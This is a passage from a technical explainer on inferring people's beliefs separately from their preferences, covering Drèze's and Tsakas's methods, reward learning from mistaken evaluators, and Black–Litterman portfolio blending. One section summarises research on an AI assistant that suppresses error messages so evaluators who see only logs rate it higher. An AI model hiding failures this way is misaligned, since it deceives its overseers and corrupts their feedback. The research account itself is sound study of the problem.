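Drèze's method works only if the principal can affect the event they are betting on, a situation economists call *moral hazard*. The usual example is a homeowner who becomes careless about fire because the house is well insured.

Suppose the principal's own wiring causes the outages. The chance of an outage is 5% if they look after the wiring and 20% if they neglect it, and looking after it takes no effort. They will look after it if they have little cover, but neglect it if they have so much that an outage would leave them better off. At some amount in between, say 50 dollars, they don't care whether the power fails.

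Now suppose the agent offers a bonus of 110 dollars if there is no outage. The principal will need more cover before they stop caring whether there is an outage. They will need 10 dollars more if a dollar in an outage is worth eleven in normal times, or 110 more if it is worth only one. The agent can find this turning point without inspecting the wiring, because the principal's bets also change there. Above it, they value extra cover as if an outage had a 20% chance, and below it as if the chance were 5%.

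*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that this behaviour is the mirror image of maxmin expected utility, because a person with influence judges each act by the most favourable probabilities they can bring about. Beliefs can be identified for much the same reason in both cases.

Drèze thought it was enough for people to believe they could influence the probability of every state. Baccelli disproves this with a three-state example, which we can adapt to the wiring. Suppose the power may fail by day, fail by night or not fail at all, and that neglect doubles the chance of each kind of failure.

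| | Failure by day | Failure by night | No failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation: chance with care | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| First explanation: chance with neglect | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| First explanation: relative value of money | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second explanation: chance with care | 2.5% | 7.5% | 90% |
| Second explanation: chance with neglect | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Second explanation: relative value of money | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |

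The principal can influence all three states, but each bet has the same value under both explanations because the chance of a failure by day always changes in proportion to the chance of a failure by night. The observer can identify the belief only if the principal can bring about at least three sets of probabilities, none of which is a weighted sum of the others.

Nor is influence necessary, since the choices of some maxmin principals identify their beliefs without it, as Baccelli points out in a companion paper.

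Baccelli's more philosophical objection is that the design reveals only how likely the principal thinks an outage is *given* how they look after the wiring. Someone seeking an expert opinion usually wants a single probability that doesn't depend on the expert's own actions. An agent that is going to take over the wiring may find the conditional probabilities more useful, but it won't know which action each probability belongs to if it never saw what the principal did. Karni's version of the design avoids this problem by assuming that the observer sees the actions, and it also allows for actions that take effort.

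Drèze accepted that his approach is of no use for events such as the weather. It is also of no use to a principal whose outages come from the public grid.

### Purchases after many warnings

Lu (2019) shows in *Bayesian Identification* that an observer can identify both people's beliefs and their state-dependent utilities from how often they choose each option in two situations, one of which gives them strictly better information than the other. If the observer knows how accurate the information is, one situation is enough. Lu suggests using the method to find biases in hiring, loan approvals and medical advice.

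Suppose a private service warns the principal before 80% of outages and on 10% of other days, and everyone knows these rates. The principal buys cover only after a warning. The agent sees the purchases but not the warnings.

As with the storm warning earlier, the price that the principal will pay after a warning is the same under both pairs. But the two principals expect different numbers of warnings:

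- under pair A, 0.10 · 0.80 + 0.90 · 0.10 = 17% of days, or about 62 a year
- under pair B, 0.01 · 0.80 + 0.99 · 0.10 = 10.7% of days, or about 39 a year

The agent can therefore infer the belief by counting the purchases. A month of data would be too little, because the expected counts would be about five and three.

UCI School of Social Sciences' *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), a summary of a talk by Lu, describes a theory that assumes people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and that signals change their beliefs but not their tastes. Tsakas notes that a further step is to use the observed frequency of choices to estimate how often the person expects each signal.

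This step can fail in the very cases where the agent needs help. If outages happen on 1% of days, warnings will come on 10.7% of days whatever the principal believes. The agent will count about 39 purchases a year and mistake a type A principal for type B. The assumption is close to the rational expectations that many reward-learning methods rely on. It is more reasonable for a loan officer who has seen how hundreds of loans turned out than for a householder who has been through two outages. The method also can't be used for a one-off event, such as a particular patient's recovery.

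### The proxy method

Tsakas proposes a way to find out what the wife of the paralysed husband believes without asking her to bet on his recovery. It uses a *proxy*, an uncertain fact that is correlated with the recovery but doesn't matter to her once she knows whether he has recovered.

In the main example, the husband joins a trial of a promising drug. He has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. His wife knows this but doesn't know which he received. The analyst asks her two questions:

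- If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 80%.
- If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 40%.

The analyst can pay her for accuracy with an ordinary scoring rule, as long as the first answer earns money only if he recovers and the second only if he doesn't. Money may be worth far more to her if he recovers, but that multiplies the value of every payment for the first answer by the same number, so she still does best by answering honestly.

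Her two answers have to average out to the 50% chance she was told. If λ is the probability she gives to his recovery during the trial, then

0.80 · λ + 0.40 · (1 − λ) = 0.50, and so λ = 0.25.

This gives her probability for every combination:

| | Recovers | Stays paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The 25% includes the help she expects from the drug. To find what she would have believed without the trial, the analyst uses only the placebo row, where the chance of recovery is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. The conventional reading of her insurance choice gave 90%. The analyst can combine the 10% with that choice to infer that money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

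### What a proxy must satisfy

Tsakas sets four conditions. The central one is that the wife has no stake in the proxy once she knows her husband's state of health. This condition would fail if the drug had lasting side effects, because she would then care whether he had taken it even after he recovered.

She must also regard some result of the proxy, here the placebo, as uninformative, so that the analyst can recover the belief she held before the trial. If the husband knows he is in a trial and she thinks hope alone might help him, then in her view even the placebo changes his chances. Tsakas suggests using a different proxy in that case, such as a gene that half of all men carry and that is linked to recovery but has no other effect. Her original belief is then her overall belief before she learns whether he has the gene.

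Her probability for the proxy must match the announced one. If she suspects the doctors of giving the drug to the patients they like, she won't believe the 50%, and the calculation will use the wrong probability. The analyst can't check this by paying her to report the chance that he got the drug, because the drug makes recovery more likely and her stake in his recovery would distort that answer too.

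Finally, the proxy must be related to the state. If she thinks the drug is useless, she will answer 50% to both questions, and any value of λ will fit. With more than two states, her answers for the different states must be linearly independent, so the proxy needs at least as many possible results as there are states. Tsakas proves that when the other three conditions hold, this condition is necessary and sufficient for identifying the belief.

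The analyst can test this last condition from the principal's answers if the principal has no stake in the proxy. The other three are assumptions that the principal's choices can contradict but never confirm.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, compares the method to *instrumental variables* in statistics. A researcher who wants to know how much schooling raises wages can be misled by comparing people with more and less schooling, because those who stay in school longer may differ in ability. The researcher may instead use the distance people grew up from a college, assuming that distance affects wages only through schooling. That assumption may be easier to defend than the claim that schooling has nothing to do with ability. Similarly, it is easier to believe that the wife doesn't care which pill her husband took, once she knows whether he has recovered,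 than that she doesn't care whether he recovers. Tsakas adds that the analyst chooses the proxy after seeing what the person has a stake in, and so can look for one that avoids that stake.

Weak proxies give unreliable estimates, just as instruments that barely affect schooling do. If the wife thought the drug helped only slightly and answered 55% and 48%, the analyst would infer a belief of about 26%. If she said 49% instead of 48%, the inferred belief would drop to 15%.

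### A proxy for the outage

An analyst who can't find a suitable proxy can usually make one. Tsakas's method is to mix real predictions with random ones and ask the person how likely a given prediction is to be real.

In the outage example, the agent could fill a box with real forecasts for tomorrow and others made by tossing a coin. It draws one that predicts an outage and tells the principal that half of the outage predictions in the box are real. It then asks how likely this one is to be real if an outage happens, and how likely if it doesn't. Suppose the principal thinks real forecasts predict 90% of outages and give a false alarm on 5% of other days. The principal of pair A should answer 87% and 27%, and the principal of pair B 94% and 46%. These answers and the announced 50% are enough to recover their beliefs of 10% and 1%, so the agent doesn't need to know how accurate the principal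 thinks the forecasts are.

The agent has to set up the box carefully, because a principal who knows how many forecasters there are and how many predictions came from a coin can work out from the announced share how many forecasters expect an outage. Even a coin-toss prediction would then come with real information, violating the condition that it be uninformative.

The bigger difficulty is that few people have thought about such questions. They can easily confuse the chance that a forecast was real given an outage with the chance of an outage given a real forecast. Small errors also matter when the believed probability is low. If the principal of pair B answers 41% instead of 46% to the second question, the agent will infer a belief of 2% instead of 1%, and if they answer 51%, no belief is consistent with their answers.

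Tsakas suggests collecting extra data on how people update their beliefs and correcting the results for errors in that updating. The later paper leaves these errors, and the confusion that complicated payments can cause, to future work. The case for the method is therefore mathematical, and its accuracy with ordinary people is still unknown.

### Choosing a design

| Design | What the agent needs to observe | Assumption that choices can't confirm | Works for one-off events? |
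|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the principal the odds | Highest price before and after the news | The principal accepts the figure, and the news doesn't change their tastes | Yes |
| Imaginary odds, or prizes compared across states | Real purchases and answers to hypothetical questions | The principal would choose as they say | Yes |
| Very large payments | Choices among enormous bets | Utility has limits that the payments can approach | Yes, at great cost |
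| Influence over the event | Many bets on an event that the principal can affect | The value of money in a state doesn't also vary with the bet | Yes, if the event is still to come |
| Purchases after warnings | A long record of choices | Signals leave tastes alone and come as often as the principal expects | No |
| Proxy | One conditional report for each state, and the known odds of the proxy | No stake in the proxy once the state is known, an uninformative result, and trust in the announced odds | Yes, including past events |

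An agent that can ask only a few questions should usually start by asking the principal how likely they think an outage is, without paying them for the answer. It can then pass on the operator's figures for a calm day and a stormy day, and ask for the highest price the principal would pay on each. These three questions take a minute or two, and the agent doesn't have to explain scoring rules. If the prices change as they should between the two days and fit the principal's first answer, the agent has reasonable grounds for choosing between A and B.

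If the answers conflict, the agent can ask what the principal would pay for the cover if a coin toss decided whether they had an outage. A principal who distrusts the operator has no reason to distrust the coin. A price near 50 suggests pair A, and one near 92 suggests pair B. The proxy questions make more sense when the principal has a reason to hide their belief and is comfortable with conditional probabilities, as a financial analyst with an undisclosed portfolio might be. These questions are probably not worth the trouble for a householder deciding on 5 dollars of cover.

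## Learning rewards from people whose beliefs are mistaken

Questions about prices and probabilities work well for a single purchase, such as outage cover, but less well for a long task, such as running a house's backup power all winter, because the principal would have to answer them for every situation that might come up. Developers often have the principal compare examples instead. The principal watches two short stretches of behaviour, each a sequence of states and actions, and says which they prefer. A learning program finds the reward function that best explains many such answers, and the agent then tries to maximize that reward. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots.

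When a principal is asked which short stretch of behavior they prefer, the task isn't finished at the end of the stretch, so their answer depends partly on what they expect to happen next. A chess player who cares only about winning will prefer a stretch in which their side captures the opponent's queen, because they expect the capture to lead to a win. If they have misjudged the position, their answer will reflect that mistake. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) examine how an agent can learn the goal without also learning the mistake.

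### Three ways to score a stretch

In these models the principal gives each stretch a score and usually picks the higher one. As with the generator, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the scores. The models differ in what the score contains:

- *Partial return* adds up the rewards within the stretch, Σ *r*(*s*, *a*).
- *Cumulative advantage* adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available, Σ [*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)], where *V* is the value of choosing the best action.
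- *Bootstrapped return* adds up the rewards and then adds the principal's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward still to come from the final state, Σ *r*(*s*, *a*) + *V*(final state).

Marklund and Van Roy illustrate the difference with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. The principal wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Suppose, for example, that the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in the second and the treasure in the seventh. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and reaching the treasure adds 10. Stretch A is one step left, and stretch B is two steps right.

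| Score | A, if the principal thinks the grid wraps | B, if the principal thinks the grid wraps |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

The mistaken principal prefers A because they think the treasure is one more step to the left. A principal who knew about the wall would value the first cell at only 4, and would prefer B by 5 to 3.

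Suppose the agent knows about the wall and has to learn the reward from the mistaken principal's answers. If it uses partial return, it cannot represent the principal's expectations. The principal keeps choosing a step left over a step right, although both cost 1, so the agent concludes that stepping left is rewarding in itself. This problem would remain even if the principal's beliefs were accurate. Marklund and Van Roy show that if expected future rewards are large enough, the agent can rank actions in almost any order, depending on which pairs it shows the principal most often.

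An agent that uses cumulative advantage assumes the principal knows how the grid works. The principal thinks moving left is best even in the first cell, where the robot would only bump into the wall. The agent can explain this only by a large reward for bumping into the wall, so it will keep bumping into it.

With bootstrapped return, the agent fits *r* and *V* together. It attributes the high value of the first cell to *V*, leaving *r* at −1 per step and 10 for the treasure. The agent then discards *V*, plans using *r* and its own knowledge of the grid, and goes right.

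### The theorem and the simulations

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general under two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes the principal's preferences over endless futures. The principal prefers the future with the higher average reward per step and, if the averages are equal, the one that gains more reward along the way. The second axiom concerns short stretches. The principal imagines one way events will continue, based on how they expect the agent to act and what they think its actions do, and prefers one stretch to another exactly when they prefer the endless future they imagine following from it.

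The imagined future's long-run share of time in each state must be the same wherever it starts, so a stretch can bring a temporary gain or loss but no permanent change. A principal violates this condition if they think that flooding the engine would ruin the generator forever and that the generator would otherwise run forever.

If the axioms hold, some pair of *r* and *V* explains all the principal's comparisons, and in every such pair *r* ranks endless futures as the principal does, even if the principal's beliefs are false. The restriction to endless futures is needed because the proof subtracts from each reward the average reward that the principal expects in the long run. That average depends on the principal's beliefs, but it is the same in every state, so subtracting it doesn't change how endless futures are ranked.

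The simulations used a 5-by-5 grid and two simulated people who both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner. One had accurate beliefs and the other thought the grid wrapped around. Each person compared pairs of random three-state stretches, and pairs that ended in the same state were excluded to make the task harder. The program recovered the shared reward from either person's answers, but it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, a lot for such a small grid, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the person's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning further. Using pairs that ended in the same state sped it up, because the value estimates for the two endings then cancel.

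The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the simulations don't show that real people do. If people ignore the future, bootstrapped return still works, with *V* equal to zero. But if they judge actions by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, all three models learn the wrong reward. People may well judge actions this way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a finding that differences in regret (cumulative advantage with the sign reversed) predict people's choices better than differences in summed reward. The paper avoids the issue by comparing whole trajectories, but this makes it harder to work out which steps caused the preference.

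### Why separation is possible here

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is consistent with any reward. Marklund and Van Roy avoid this result partly by assuming that the principal is more likely to make a choice with a higher score, which lets the agent rule out the opposite reward. That assumption alone wouldn't let the agent tell the optimistic owner of the generator from the needy one. The agent can tell them apart because it shows the principal what happened as well as what it did.

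Suppose the principal compares two hour-long power outages. In one, someone tries the generator and it starts. In the other, nobody tries it and the house stays dark. Success is worth 4 to the optimistic principal and 8 to the needy one, and an attempt subtracts 1 for both, so they prefer the first outage by 3 and 7 respectively. If the first outage also included a trip for fuel that subtracted another 5, the optimistic principal would choose it 12% of the time and the needy one 88%. Their beliefs about whether the generator will start don't affect these choices, because they have seen it start. Once the agent knows what success is worth to the principal, it can infer from how often they tried the generator that they put its chance of starting at 0.5 if they are the optimistic principal, or 0.25 if they are the needy one.

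The agent also needs some pairs whose two stretches start in different states, because the proof compares steps that begin in different states and end in the same one. Without such pairs, the principal's false expectations can re-enter the reward through reward shaping. Adding *h*(next state) − *h*(current state) to each step's reward and subtracting *h*(final state) from the final value changes a stretch's score only by −*h*(first state), which cancels when both stretches start in the same state.

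In the row of seven cells, the agent could move all of the mistaken principal's *V* into the reward. A step left from the second cell would be worth 0, a step right −2, and bumping into the wall −1. An agent that plans five or more steps ahead would still go right, because the false expectations cancel along the way, but one that plans only three would walk to the wall and stay there. So the principal's beliefs and wants are not fully separated, although an agent that plans far enough ahead in the same environment may still act correctly. The data rule out some or all alternative rewards like this one if the same action leads to different states in different stretches. People who rate chatbots usually compare two answers to one prompt, and such comparisons don't rule out these alternatives.

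Different starting points don't help if the principal grades a stretch by the progress it makes. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending their model with a term for the first state, which would allow for such grading. But if that term can take any value, it can absorb −*h*(first state), and the ambiguity returns even when the starting points differ.

### Earlier attempts to infer beliefs as well

Researchers had tried to learn beliefs and rewards from actions alone. The 2015 study *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* combined preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation in one statistical model and calculated how likely each combination was. In one example, a man walks past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe. He may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or he may have taken a longer route to avoid a tempting donut store.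 The model gives both explanations some probability, and how much depends on its starting assumptions. In another example, someone chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe, and 54% of the 50 people asked agreed.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a program that first observes people doing tasks with known rewards and infers what they think their actions do. It then uses those beliefs to infer what people want in new tasks. One known task isn't enough, because the program could explain any behaviour by assuming the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal. In simulations, a method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did much worse.

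Reddy and colleagues also tested the first half of the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with small thrusters. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. When the program inferred where each player was trying to go and chose thrusters to get there, players crashed significantly less often. Their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The program may not have found a belief in the ordinary sense, since the researchers acknowledge that people can know the physics and still plan with a simpler version.

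### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Bootstrapped return assumes the principal sees every state in the stretch, but often they see only a log or a final answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user may think the assistant never tried to install it, when in fact the installation failed and the assistant hid the error. A user who isn't suspicious enough will rate that log above one that shows an error, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

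Lang and colleagues prove that when each situation always produces the same observation, any suboptimal policy that standard training favours must make the AI look better than it is, sacrifice real value to avoid looking worse than it is, or both.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs helps but may not be enough to determine what they want. Suppose two hidden histories produce the same log, the evaluator considers them equally likely, and their ratings imply that the log is worth 5. The histories could be worth 5 each, or 0 and 10. Unlike the ambiguity from reward shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. In four small tests where standard training failed, a program given the evaluator's exact beliefs found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

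Nobody could write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible history. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about a smaller number of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If the evaluator praises a hand that is only in front of the ball, and the agent knows the evaluator thinks the hand has grasped it, the agent can attribute the praise to grasping. The ambiguity about what the evaluator wants disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about what they see vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The agent must still be given the correct model of those beliefs, or a model flexible enough to include the correct one. The work is theoretical, and its suggestion of building such models from large AI systems is untested.

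### Recent work on imperfect people

A principal's expectations also depend on how capable they think the agent is. A short road along a cliff may suit an expert driver but not a clumsy one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues showed people a video of a self-driving car driving either well or badly, then asked them to compare faster and more cautious driving. People who saw the bad driving chose caution more often than those who saw the good driving (46 people per group, *p* = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

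In a simulated grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues then varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the evaluator thought it did. When the agent acted at random half the time, it scored −7.36 with an evaluator who knew this and −8.45 with one who thought it never did. But when the agent acted at random 10% of the time, it did better with an evaluator who thought it never did. The method doesn't learn the evaluator's beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues suggest correcting them by showing evaluators typical, unselected examples of the agent's current behavior.

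Other work drops the assumption that people already know what is best for them. Someone trying out film genres may watch several westerns before finding that they prefer thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can learn from such a person. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, it can learn at most which action is best. It can learn how much the person values each action, up to a constant, if it also assumes that the person's estimates approach the truth and that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, according to a known rule. In both cases, the observer makes assumptions about how the person learns and never infers what they believe at any moment. This approach suits a viewer who finds out after each film whether they liked it, but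 not someone who rarely sees how their choices turn out.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns rewards from several people, none of whom needs to act well. The program is given a declared limit on how far each person's behaviour may fall short of the best. It keeps every reward function under which everyone stays within their limit, so adding a person can only narrow the set. If the people vary enough, it can recover the right set even when none of them comes close to the best behaviour. But it has no model of beliefs, and treats the effect of a false belief like any other shortfall. If a false belief makes someone fall short by more than their declared limit, the program will exclude the true reward.

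People also differ in how far ahead they look. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fit one shared reward and let the planning distance change with the situation. On new episodes, the method predicted the actions of 52 people crossing a simulated road with 65% accuracy, up from 55% for a standard method. For 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway, accuracy rose from 63% to 72%. These better predictions don't show that the learned reward is right. The method learns how far ahead people look, from a short list of distances, but not what they expect to happen. It trains its planners in the real simulator, so it would have to attribute the effects of a false belief about traffic to short-sightedness or to the reward.

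### Signs that a reward contains a false belief

The clearest sign that a mistaken belief has affected the learned reward is that it rewards a step the principal only thought was useful. Suppose the principal believes that running the generator for ten minutes every evening makes it more likely to start in an outage, but the service records show no effect. The principal will prefer stretches of behavior that include the evening run. An agent that uses partial return will learn that the run is good in itself and keep burning fuel on it.

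To check, the agent can extend both stretches until the next outage is over and have the generator start in both. A principal who wanted the run only as a precaution will then prefer the stretch without it, because it saves fuel. Ending both stretches right after the run would make the test unfair, even if the agent's records describe the two final states identically. The principal would think the generator was in better condition in the stretch with the run, and that belief would affect the reward the agent infers for the run.

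An inferred reward is also suspect if it changes when the agent shows the principal a different mix of pairs to compare, which can happen when a partial-return model is fitted to people who think ahead. It is likewise suspect if it changes when the principal learns a fact, for instance if they stop preferring the evening run after reading the service records. If a preference doesn't change, that may only be because the principal doesn't trust the new information, as with the grid operator's figures.

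When evaluators see only logs, developers can give them the full record for a sample of cases. If ratings of the logs keep rising while ratings of the full records don't, the agent is probably learning to earn high ratings based on what the evaluators believe happened rather than what actually happened.

Developers can also ask people about their beliefs directly. *RENEW* (2026) asks people which of two imagined stretches of behavior is more physically plausible, because someone asked which is better may choose the one where the robot arrives sooner by passing through a wall. It uses the answers to correct the agent's model of the world. This correction assumes that people's physical intuitions are sound. If the agent's model is already accurate, the same question can test the principal's beliefs. Someone who finds it plausible that a robot leaves the grid on the left and reappears on the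 right probably relies on that belief in their other comparisons too.

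## Portfolio construction: reading beliefs from holdings and blending in views

Investment managers also infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. How a principal divides their savings among shares, bonds and cash depends on the returns they expect and on how much they dislike risk. Most reward-learning methods assume something about the principal's beliefs and attribute everything else in the behaviour to what the principal wants. A popular method in portfolio construction instead assumes an attitude to risk and attributes everything else in the holdings to the returns the principal expects.

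### From holdings to expected returns

The method builds on the *mean-variance* model that Harry Markowitz published in 1952. An investor can hold several risky assets as well as cash, which earns a safe rate of interest. The model uses four quantities:

- μ is the list of expected returns on the risky assets, each measured as the excess over the interest on cash.
- Σ is the *covariance matrix*, which holds the variance of each asset's return on its diagonal and, elsewhere, how strongly each pair of returns moves together.
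- *w* is the list of holdings, as shares of the investor's wealth.
- δ is the investor's risk aversion, meaning how much expected return they would give up to avoid variance.

The investor chooses *w* to make this as large as possible:

*w*′μ − (δ/2) · *w*′Σ*w*

The first term is the portfolio's expected return, and *w*′Σ*w* is its variance. The mark ′ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. At the best *w*, adding a little more of any asset would raise the expected return by exactly the amount the investor requires to accept the extra risk. This gives μ = δΣ*w*, or equivalently *w* = (1/δ)Σ⁻¹μ.

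In principle, a manager could estimate μ and calculate *w*. But the answer is extremely sensitive to errors in μ, and the calculation puts the most money into whichever assets the manager has overrated most. Florencio (2026), in *Grounding Investor Views*, reviews several studies that found this. In the early 1990s, Fischer Black and Robert Litterman proposed starting from the holdings instead. *Reverse optimization* works backwards from a portfolio to the expected returns that would make it the best choice:

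Π = δΣ*w*

Suppose the principal from the outage example has 60% of their savings in a fund of electricity companies (asset 1) and 40% in a fund of food companies (asset 2). The returns have volatilities of 20% and 15% and are mildly correlated, so that, written row by row, Σ = [0.04, 0.01; 0.01, 0.0225]. Then

Σ*w* = (0.04 · 0.6 + 0.01 · 0.4, 0.01 · 0.6 + 0.0225 · 0.4) = (0.028, 0.015).

If δ is 2.5, the implied returns Π are 7% and 3.75%. If δ is 5, they are 14% and 7.5%. Doubling δ and Π together leaves *w* unchanged, so a principal who is twice as risk-averse and expects twice the returns holds the same portfolio. This is the same ambiguity as between pairs A and B. Here it is limited to one unknown number, δ, only because the model assumes that the principal knows Σ and has no stake in either fund.

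Managers usually set δ by convention. Florencio gives the standard formula, which divides the market's expected excess return by its variance. The portfolio in the example has a variance of 0.0228, so setting δ to 2.5 assumes that it will earn 5.7% more than cash, and setting δ to 5 assumes 11.4%. Abou Rjaily, Roncalli and Xu (2024), in *Risk Factor, Risk Premium and Black-Litterman Model*, instead assume a Sharpe ratio, which is the expected excess return divided by the volatility. The two values of δ in the example correspond to Sharpe ratios of 0.38 and 0.75. Either way, the figure for the investor's risk aversion depends on a forecast for the whole portfolio.

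### Blending in a view

Now suppose the agent has a *view*, an explicit forecast with a stated confidence. The Black–Litterman model combines it with the implied returns.

The model treats the true expected returns μ as unknown. Before hearing any views, the investor believes that μ is normally distributed around Π with covariance τΣ. The number τ, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, is smaller the more the investor trusts Π. A view is then a noisy measurement of μ:

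*Q* = *P*μ + ε

*P* specifies which assets the view is about, *Q* is the forecast return, and ε is an error with mean zero and variance Ω. A confident view has a small Ω. With several views, *P* has one row per view, *Q* is a list, and Ω is a matrix.

Chen, Da and Schaumburg (2015), in *Implementing Black-Litterman using an Equivalent Formula and Equity Analyst Target Prices*, derive the blend as a regression of μ on the view. The investor expected the view to be *P*Π, so the surprise is *Q* − *P*Π. The variance of the surprise is *P*τΣ*P*′ + Ω, the uncertainty about μ plus the error in the view. The covariance between μ and the view is τΣ*P*′. As in any regression, the covariance divided by the variance shows how far to move for each unit of surprise, so the new estimate is

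μ = Π + τΣ*P*′(*P*τΣ*P*′ + Ω)⁻¹(*Q* − *P*Π).

Suppose δ is 2.5, τ is 0.05, and the view is that the electricity fund will return 3%, with a variance of 0.002. Then:

1. *P* is (1, 0), so the surprise is 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04.
2. The variance of the surprise is 0.05 · 0.04 + 0.002 = 0.004.
3. The covariances are 0.05 · (0.04, 0.01) = (0.002, 0.0005).
4. The regression coefficients are therefore 0.5 and 0.125, and the expected returns change by −2 and −0.5 percentage points.

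The blended returns are 5% and 3.25%. Putting them into *w* = (1/δ)Σ⁻¹μ gives holdings of 40% in each fund, with the other 20% in cash. Some versions of the model add the remaining uncertainty about μ to Σ before this step, which gives holdings of 39% and 38%.

The view wasn't about the food fund, but the fund's expected return fell because the two funds tend to move together. Its holding stayed at 40% because the fund also adds less risk when the principal owns less of the electricity fund. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, the best portfolio is the original one plus or minus some amount of the assets that the views are about.

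The view's variance of 0.002 equals the variance of the starting belief about asset 1, so the blended estimate is halfway between 7% and 3%. Many managers set Ω in proportion to *P*τΣ*P*′ in this way. Florencio calls the choice of proportion ad hoc because its only basis is the analyst's willingness to pick a number.

The original model also doesn't use the investor's own holdings. Black and Litterman wanted an investor without views to hold the market portfolio, so they calculated Π from the market's holdings (Kolm, Ritter and Simonian, 2021, *Black-Litterman and Beyond*). This gives a sensible, diversified default and keeps one client's mistakes out of the starting estimate. But because the starting belief comes from the market, an agent that uses it learns nothing about what its principal expects.

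### How the assumed risk aversion changes the advice

The same holdings and the same 3% view lead to different advice if the agent assumes a different δ.

| | δ = 1 | δ = 2.5 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied returns before the view | 2.8%, 1.5% | 7%, 3.75% | 14%, 7.5% |
| Blended returns | 2.9%, 1.525% | 5%, 3.25% | 8.5%, 6.125% |
| New holdings | 62.5%, 40% | 40%, 40% | 32.5%, 40% |

Before the view is added, the recommended portfolio is the same in all three columns. Afterwards, an agent that assumes a δ of 5 sells nearly half of the electricity fund, while one that assumes a δ of 1 buys a little more, because the 3% forecast is far below the 14% return expected under a δ of 5 but slightly above the 2.8% expected under a δ of 1.

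The problem disappears if the view is stated relative to the implied return. If an analyst thinks the electricity fund will return half of what the portfolio implies, and τ and Ω are unchanged, the new holding is 42.5% for any value of δ. The storm warning in the outage example worked the same way. A forecast of a 3% return is more like the grid operator's figure of 1%, so the agent has to know which estimate it replaces.

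Standard inverse reinforcement learning would interpret the portfolio differently, because it assumes that the principal knows the funds' true expected returns. Suppose these are 3.5% and 1.875%. An observer who makes this assumption will infer a δ of 1.25 and leave the portfolio alone, because it suits someone that tolerant of risk. An observer who instead assumes a δ of 2.5 will infer that the principal expects 7% and 3.75%, and will cut the holdings to 30% and 20% after learning the true returns. The first observer will let the principal take too much risk if the principal is overoptimistic, and the second will wrongly override a principal who is just more tolerant of risk.

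The agent can find out which assumption is closer by giving the principal the true figures, as in the outage example. A principal who accepts them and still wants 60% and 40% has a δ of 1.25, and one who now wants 30% and 20% has a δ of 2.5.

### Needs and principles mistaken for forecasts

A single δ can't represent a principal's reason to favour or avoid a particular asset, so reverse optimization turns any such reason into a forecast.

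Suppose the principal works for an electricity company, and their pay rises and falls with the industry's fortunes as if they already had 20% of their savings in the electricity fund. They expect returns of 7% and 3.75% and have a δ of 2.5. They would otherwise hold 60% in the electricity fund, but because of their job they hold only 40%. With outside income, the condition for the best portfolio becomes

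μ = δ(Σ*w* + *c*),

where *c* is the covariance of each asset's return with that income. Here *c* is 0.2 times the first column of Σ, or (0.008, 0.002). An agent that leaves *c* out will underestimate the principal's expected returns by δ*c*, which is 2 and 0.5 percentage points. It will infer 5% and 3.25%, exactly the returns that the pessimistic view produced above.

Another principal refuses to own electricity companies because they burn coal. With the same expected returns and the same δ, this principal holds nothing in the electricity fund and about 67% in the food fund.

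| Principal | Holdings | Returns the principal expects | Returns the agent infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 40%, 40% | 5%, 3.25% | 5%, 3.25% |
| Employee | 40%, 40% | 7%, 3.75% | 5%, 3.25% |
| Objector | 0%, 67% | 7%, 3.75% | 1.7%, 3.75% |

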